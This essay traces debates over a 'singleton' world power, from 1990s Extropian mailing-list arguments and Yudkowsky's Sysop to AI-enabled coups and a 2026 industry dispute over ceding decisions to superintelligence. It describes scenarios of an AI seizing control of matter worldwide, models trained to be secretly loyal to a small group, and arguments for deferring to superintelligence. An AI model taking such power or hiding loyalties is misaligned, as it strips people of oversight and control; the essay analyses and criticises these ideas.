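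Yudkowsky replied that the maximum complexity of an attack produced by random errors grows only with the logarithm of computing power, so defences need to grow no faster than that. A ten-billion-fold rise in computing power, from 10^30 to 10^40 operations a second, would raise the logarithm by a third. He left out deliberate attacks because he then believed that all sufficiently intelligent minds arrive at the same goals. He has since abandoned that belief, and without it his answer covers only accidental attacks.

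Bostrom also hoped that a singleton could prevent extreme inequality. If one state or small elite gained a decisive advantage, it might form a singleton alone and keep the benefits. If people agreed to set up a singleton first, it could prevent this and share the benefits more fairly.

Bostrom cited the long growth of political units, from bands of hunters to nation states and international bodies, as evidence that a singleton was likely. The twentieth century fits this trend poorly. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mainly because empires broke up. International bodies multiplied over the same period, but none can overrule a major power.

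### "Noncoercive world government"

Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, suggested in November 1998 calling what Bostrom described "noncoercive world government". He added that if the words sounded odd together, that probably reflected how hard it was to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires at once.

Bostrom answered with an example in which everyone is an upload. A singleton could arrange the uploads' world so that they physically could not injure or rob one another, or forcibly stop others from joining a voluntary community. Nobody would need to threaten anyone to prevent these acts.

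This reply works for acts that nearly everybody agrees are crimes, but it leaves some tension between McCluskey's two words because it moves the coercion to an earlier stage. Somebody has to decide what counts as injury or property before building those definitions into the world, and a person who disagrees can't break the rule and argue the case in court.

Other Extropians wanted many centres of power. In his comment on Vinge, the computer scientist Alexander Chislenko hoped for a "free-market Society of Mind" and feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", named after the *Star Trek* collective that absorbs everyone it meets. He had begun designing such a market. Independent agents would exchange information about what they valued, and other agents would, without coercion, coordinate them and settle who owned which knowledge. He did not explain what would happen if a powerful agent ignored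 their decisions. Brin, the novelist, put his trust in mutual accountability, which depends on the open flow of information. He thought science, justice, democracy and markets all need it.

Bostrom himself stated the most serious objection to a singleton in 2005, which is that "all the eggs are in one basket". If a country adopts a ruinous system today, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, or show its people that life could be better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so its failure would be total and perhaps permanent.

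On Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan previewed his chapter on this danger for a book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan observed that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China changed course after Mao's death. In the finished chapter, he argued that a world government would face no freer rivals, and that life extension could remove the problem of succession. He guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5 percent chance of arising within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. The mechanism is plausible, and a ruling AI could also avoid the problem of succession because it would not die of old age.

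A simple calculation supports both sides. Suppose the world has ten powers whose fates are independent.

- Each has a 10 percent chance of being a tyranny a century from now. The chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. For a single world government it is one in ten.
- Each has a 1 percent chance per century of releasing a weapon that kills everyone. With ten powers the chance that at least one does so is almost 10 percent. With one power it is 1 percent.

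Having many powers protects people against failures that are fatal only if they happen everywhere, such as tyranny, but exposes them to failures that are fatal if they happen once. The post *Singleton* makes a similar comparison, arguing that a world government would help with nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous technology, but that a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk. Real powers are not independent, since they copy and conquer each other, so this comparison overstates how well a divided world protects against tyranny.

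### An operating system for the Solar System

Yudkowsky proposed a singleton that no human would run. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he expected that the first friendly superintelligence would probably install "one underlying operating system for the Solar System". He called it the Sysop, after the system operator who manages a computer network.

Yudkowsky argued for a single world power by criticising *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which uploads live peacefully in many separate communities. He saw a problem whether attack or defence turned out to be stronger. If attack is stronger, one aggressive AI can destroy everyone who is not already behind the shields of another superintelligence. He compared waiting for such an AI to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor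 is 63 percent after 100 AIs and 99 percent after 500. If defence is stronger, a cruel ruler can torture trillions of captive minds behind a wall that no rescuer can break.

The Sysop would remove both problems by controlling matter itself. Yudkowsky pictured the transition roughly as follows:

1. The AI develops nanotechnology as quickly as it can.
2. It turns itself into the Sysop, or builds one.
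3. It sends microscopic machines over the whole Earth.
4. It offers everybody a choice between staying on Earth and uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System for each person who uploads.

After that, people would hardly notice it. They could do whatever they liked with their own matter, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at your house would get an "illegal operation" error. Creating a new citizen would require a minimum amount of living space, so that people could not copy themselves into poverty.

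Yudkowsky listed the obvious objections to a single world power, including that no single entity deserves so much power and that relying on just one is unsafe. He treated these as factual claims that the AI would check. If a friendly AI found them to be true, it would set up several independent civilisations instead. But his list also included the claim that imposing any one moral rule on everybody is morally unacceptable. That is not a factual claim in the ordinary sense, and an AI that weighed it would already be deciding the question for everyone.

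*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a pseudonymous recollection, places Yudkowsky's first public talk at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001, with five people in the audience. They supposedly objected, good-humouredly, that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The account appeared more than twenty years later and its author is hostile to Yudkowsky's present views, so it is weak evidence of what anyone said. But the archive contains the same complaint from December 2001, when the novelist Damien Broderick suggested calling the Sysop a custodian or a steward, and found the idea "rather offensive" under any name.

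Yudkowsky answered that these words brought in human politics, whereas the Sysop "is not a human mind". He argued that people evolved to abuse power because their ancestors gained from it, and that a designed mind need not share that tendency. If the Sysop had no wish to interfere in your private life, that could protect you as reliably as a law of physics. He also insisted that the Sysop was a prediction of what a friendly superintelligence would do, not a decision he was making.

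His point about human evolution is reasonable, but it shows only that a machine could lack the desire to dominate. Omohundro later argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek resources, which suggests that a machine without that desire might still try to dominate. And someone would still have decided to build the AI that made the decision.

### "Singletons Rule OK"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November 2008 with an *Overcoming Bias* post called "Singletons Rule OK". He was replying to Hanson, who had just written with horror about "total tech wars", in which each side believes the winner will take everything. Yudkowsky found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued that rivals would spend enormous resources on deterrence and race to burn the cosmic commons, and that nobody could guarantee an end to slavery or child abuse. He also argued, in terms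 a libertarian might accept, that selling the universe to the highest bidder requires a central system of property rights.

He also described a second-best plan in case no AI could improve fast enough to take over. Uploads would set up a constitution in the form of an operating system, and a majority vote would control the highest level of access.

Several commenters rejected this. One wrote that absolute power terrified him whoever held it. He argued that a group would fight over the controls, a democracy could "be rushed off a cliff", and someone would have to write the first constitution. He preferred competing powers, even with many casualties, because he thought a tyrant would sooner or later capture any singleton and freedom could then never return. Yudkowsky answered that Lord Acton's remark about power corrupting applied to humans, though he admitted that trusting the humans who set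 up the AI was "not simple".

Another commenter proposed a simpler way to stop private torture chambers. A hundred concerned neighbours could threaten the culprit with giant lasers. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know what was happening inside, and the commenter replied that a healthy society can require verifiable accounts of how people use their resources. This is a serious alternative to a central ruler, but if the neighbours can reliably inspect and punish everyone, they are enforcing a common code, which would count as a singleton under Bostrom's 2005 definition. The commenter recognised this and replied that, under such a broad definition, we already live in a singleton.

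The readers also disagreed about whether people could reverse a choice between a singleton and competition. One thought that people who are uncertain about morality should favour a singleton, because it can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall a wave of settlers. Another thought that competition can turn into a singleton but not the reverse. Bostrom's definition supports the second view, because a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and so will end only if it chooses to.

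Hanson himself objected to the attempt to create a singleton, though he granted that people might want one if they could choose the right sort. Announcing a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounded to him like a declaration of war on everybody else. Even if AIs turned out unable to take over easily, the announcement could start a harmful conflict. Yudkowsky protested that he had not stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the world whenever he went to a supermarket. His reply described his own intentions, but Hanson worried about how frightened rivals would respond. The present suspicion between the United States and China gives that worry more weight than it had in 2008.

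### Coups

Since about 2023, fears of a single world ruler have increasingly focused on particular people. Two of OpenAI's founders had already warned Musk about an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), a set of notes by the futurist David Wood (dw2), argues that the few humans who will control the most advanced systems deserve as much attention as the danger of losing control of the AI.

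*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how a small group could use AI to seize power. Besides the replacement of soldiers and officials, it describes three ways the AI might come to serve such a group. A head of state could openly have military systems built to obey him alone. A company's leaders, or a few of its engineers, could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. That loyalty might survive as the model helped to train its successors and as governments installed those successors in armies and ministries. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

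They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. Governments should make sure that no single official commands all the military's AI, and several institutions should have access to the strongest abilities. These proposals put Brin's mutual accountability into practice. The last one also adds risk, because each additional institution with dangerous abilities might misuse them or have them stolen.

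A coup in one country could create a singleton if that country already had a decisive lead over the others, because whoever seized its government would inherit the lead. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to secure a lasting advantage therefore depends on its members remaining democracies, under conditions that Davidson and his co-authors expect to make coups easier. Their scenarios have no close precedent, so nobody can say how likely such a coup is.

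### Shares in a superintelligence

Bostrom has turned from the question of who should rule to the ownership of AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposed that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to anyone in the world, including foreign citizens and governments. The host government would regulate the companies, and stronger corporate governance rules would protect shareholders. He argued that this model was less exclusive than a secret national project like the Manhattan Project. He also argued that it was easier to start than an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics, because it uses existing companies and laws. He did not present it as ideal.

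Broad ownership of AI companies might ease a race between countries. A Chinese pension fund that owned part of an American laboratory would gain from its success, which would reduce what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called enmity, or how much each side minds the other winning. But the host government could seize the company or cancel foreigners' shares just when they became most valuable. Shareholders would also have little power over a company once its AI could operate without their money.

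The proposal also divides the benefits very unequally. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorest half of humanity owns about 2 percent of the world's wealth. If people bought shares in proportion to their wealth, that half would get about 2 percent of the returns, compared with 50 percent under Yudkowsky's six-billionth shares. Bostrom's plan is far more practical than the Sysop, largely because it does not redistribute existing property.

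### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began quarrelling publicly on 25 November 2026 over whether people should let a superintelligence decide for them. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-or-death decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, both said they favoured keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

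Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and that an AI that governs society is different from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The opinions of some employees do not establish a company's policy, and the companies that criticised the idea compete with Anthropic for customers and staff.

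Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes, but many tasks lie in between. An official might ask an AI to rank hospital patients, then to draft the health budget, then to predict which laws will work. Each is a task, but a government that followed the AI's advice on all of them would have handed over much of its work without deciding to. It matters more whether people can still refuse the advice and manage without it, which requires that they still know how to do the work themselves.

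The Extropians had the same argument in December 1998, in blunter terms. Yudkowsky wrote that he was willing to "default to the opinions of superintelligence", even if he knew that humanity would die as a result. He thought superintelligence alone should make such decisions if possible, given humanity's dismal record. Paul Hughes, another member, had told him that he would choose survival over logic every time. Yudkowsky replied that one should not confuse logic with intelligence. He later changed his mind, and nobody in the 2026 dispute is known to have taken a position as extreme as his was in 1998.

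### Objections without the libertarians

Several objections from the 1990s have returned in new forms. McCluskey doubted that a world authority could avoid coercion, and people now ask whose instructions an AI will follow when its users disagree. Chislenko's market of minds resembles the case for keeping several competing laboratories. Bostrom's warning about putting all our eggs in one basket has become a worry about "lock-in", in which whoever controls the first superintelligence fixes the world's values for good. In most cases nobody has shown that later writers took these ideas from the forums, and the fear of concentrated power is much older than the forums.

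The objection to government itself has largely disappeared. Many Extropians would have opposed a world authority that taxed people and enforced its laws, even if it governed well. Today's critics of concentrated power mostly want governments to do more, through audits, licences and divided command of military AI. The change began within transhumanism. In IEET's *Problems of Transhumanism*, the sociologist James Hughes wrote that most transhumanists preferred democracy to any existing alternative. Many nevertheless doubted that ordinary people could judge their own interests, he added, and some thought it more effective to win over powerful elites.

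The hope of escaping has faded too. Extropians talked of leaving for space or private communities and using encryption to keep rulers out. In 2005, Bostrom still mentioned that cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to form. Current papers on AI and power rarely discuss escape or cryptography as a defense, perhaps because the strongest AI runs in a few enormous data centers that cannot be moved or hidden.

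Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is a prominent exception. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up defensive technologies such as vaccines, secure software and encryption, so that people could be safe without a central authority. His plan would reduce the danger from an aggressive AI, but it doesn't solve the other half of Yudkowsky's problem from 2001, because strong defences would also protect a tyrant from anyone trying to free his subjects.
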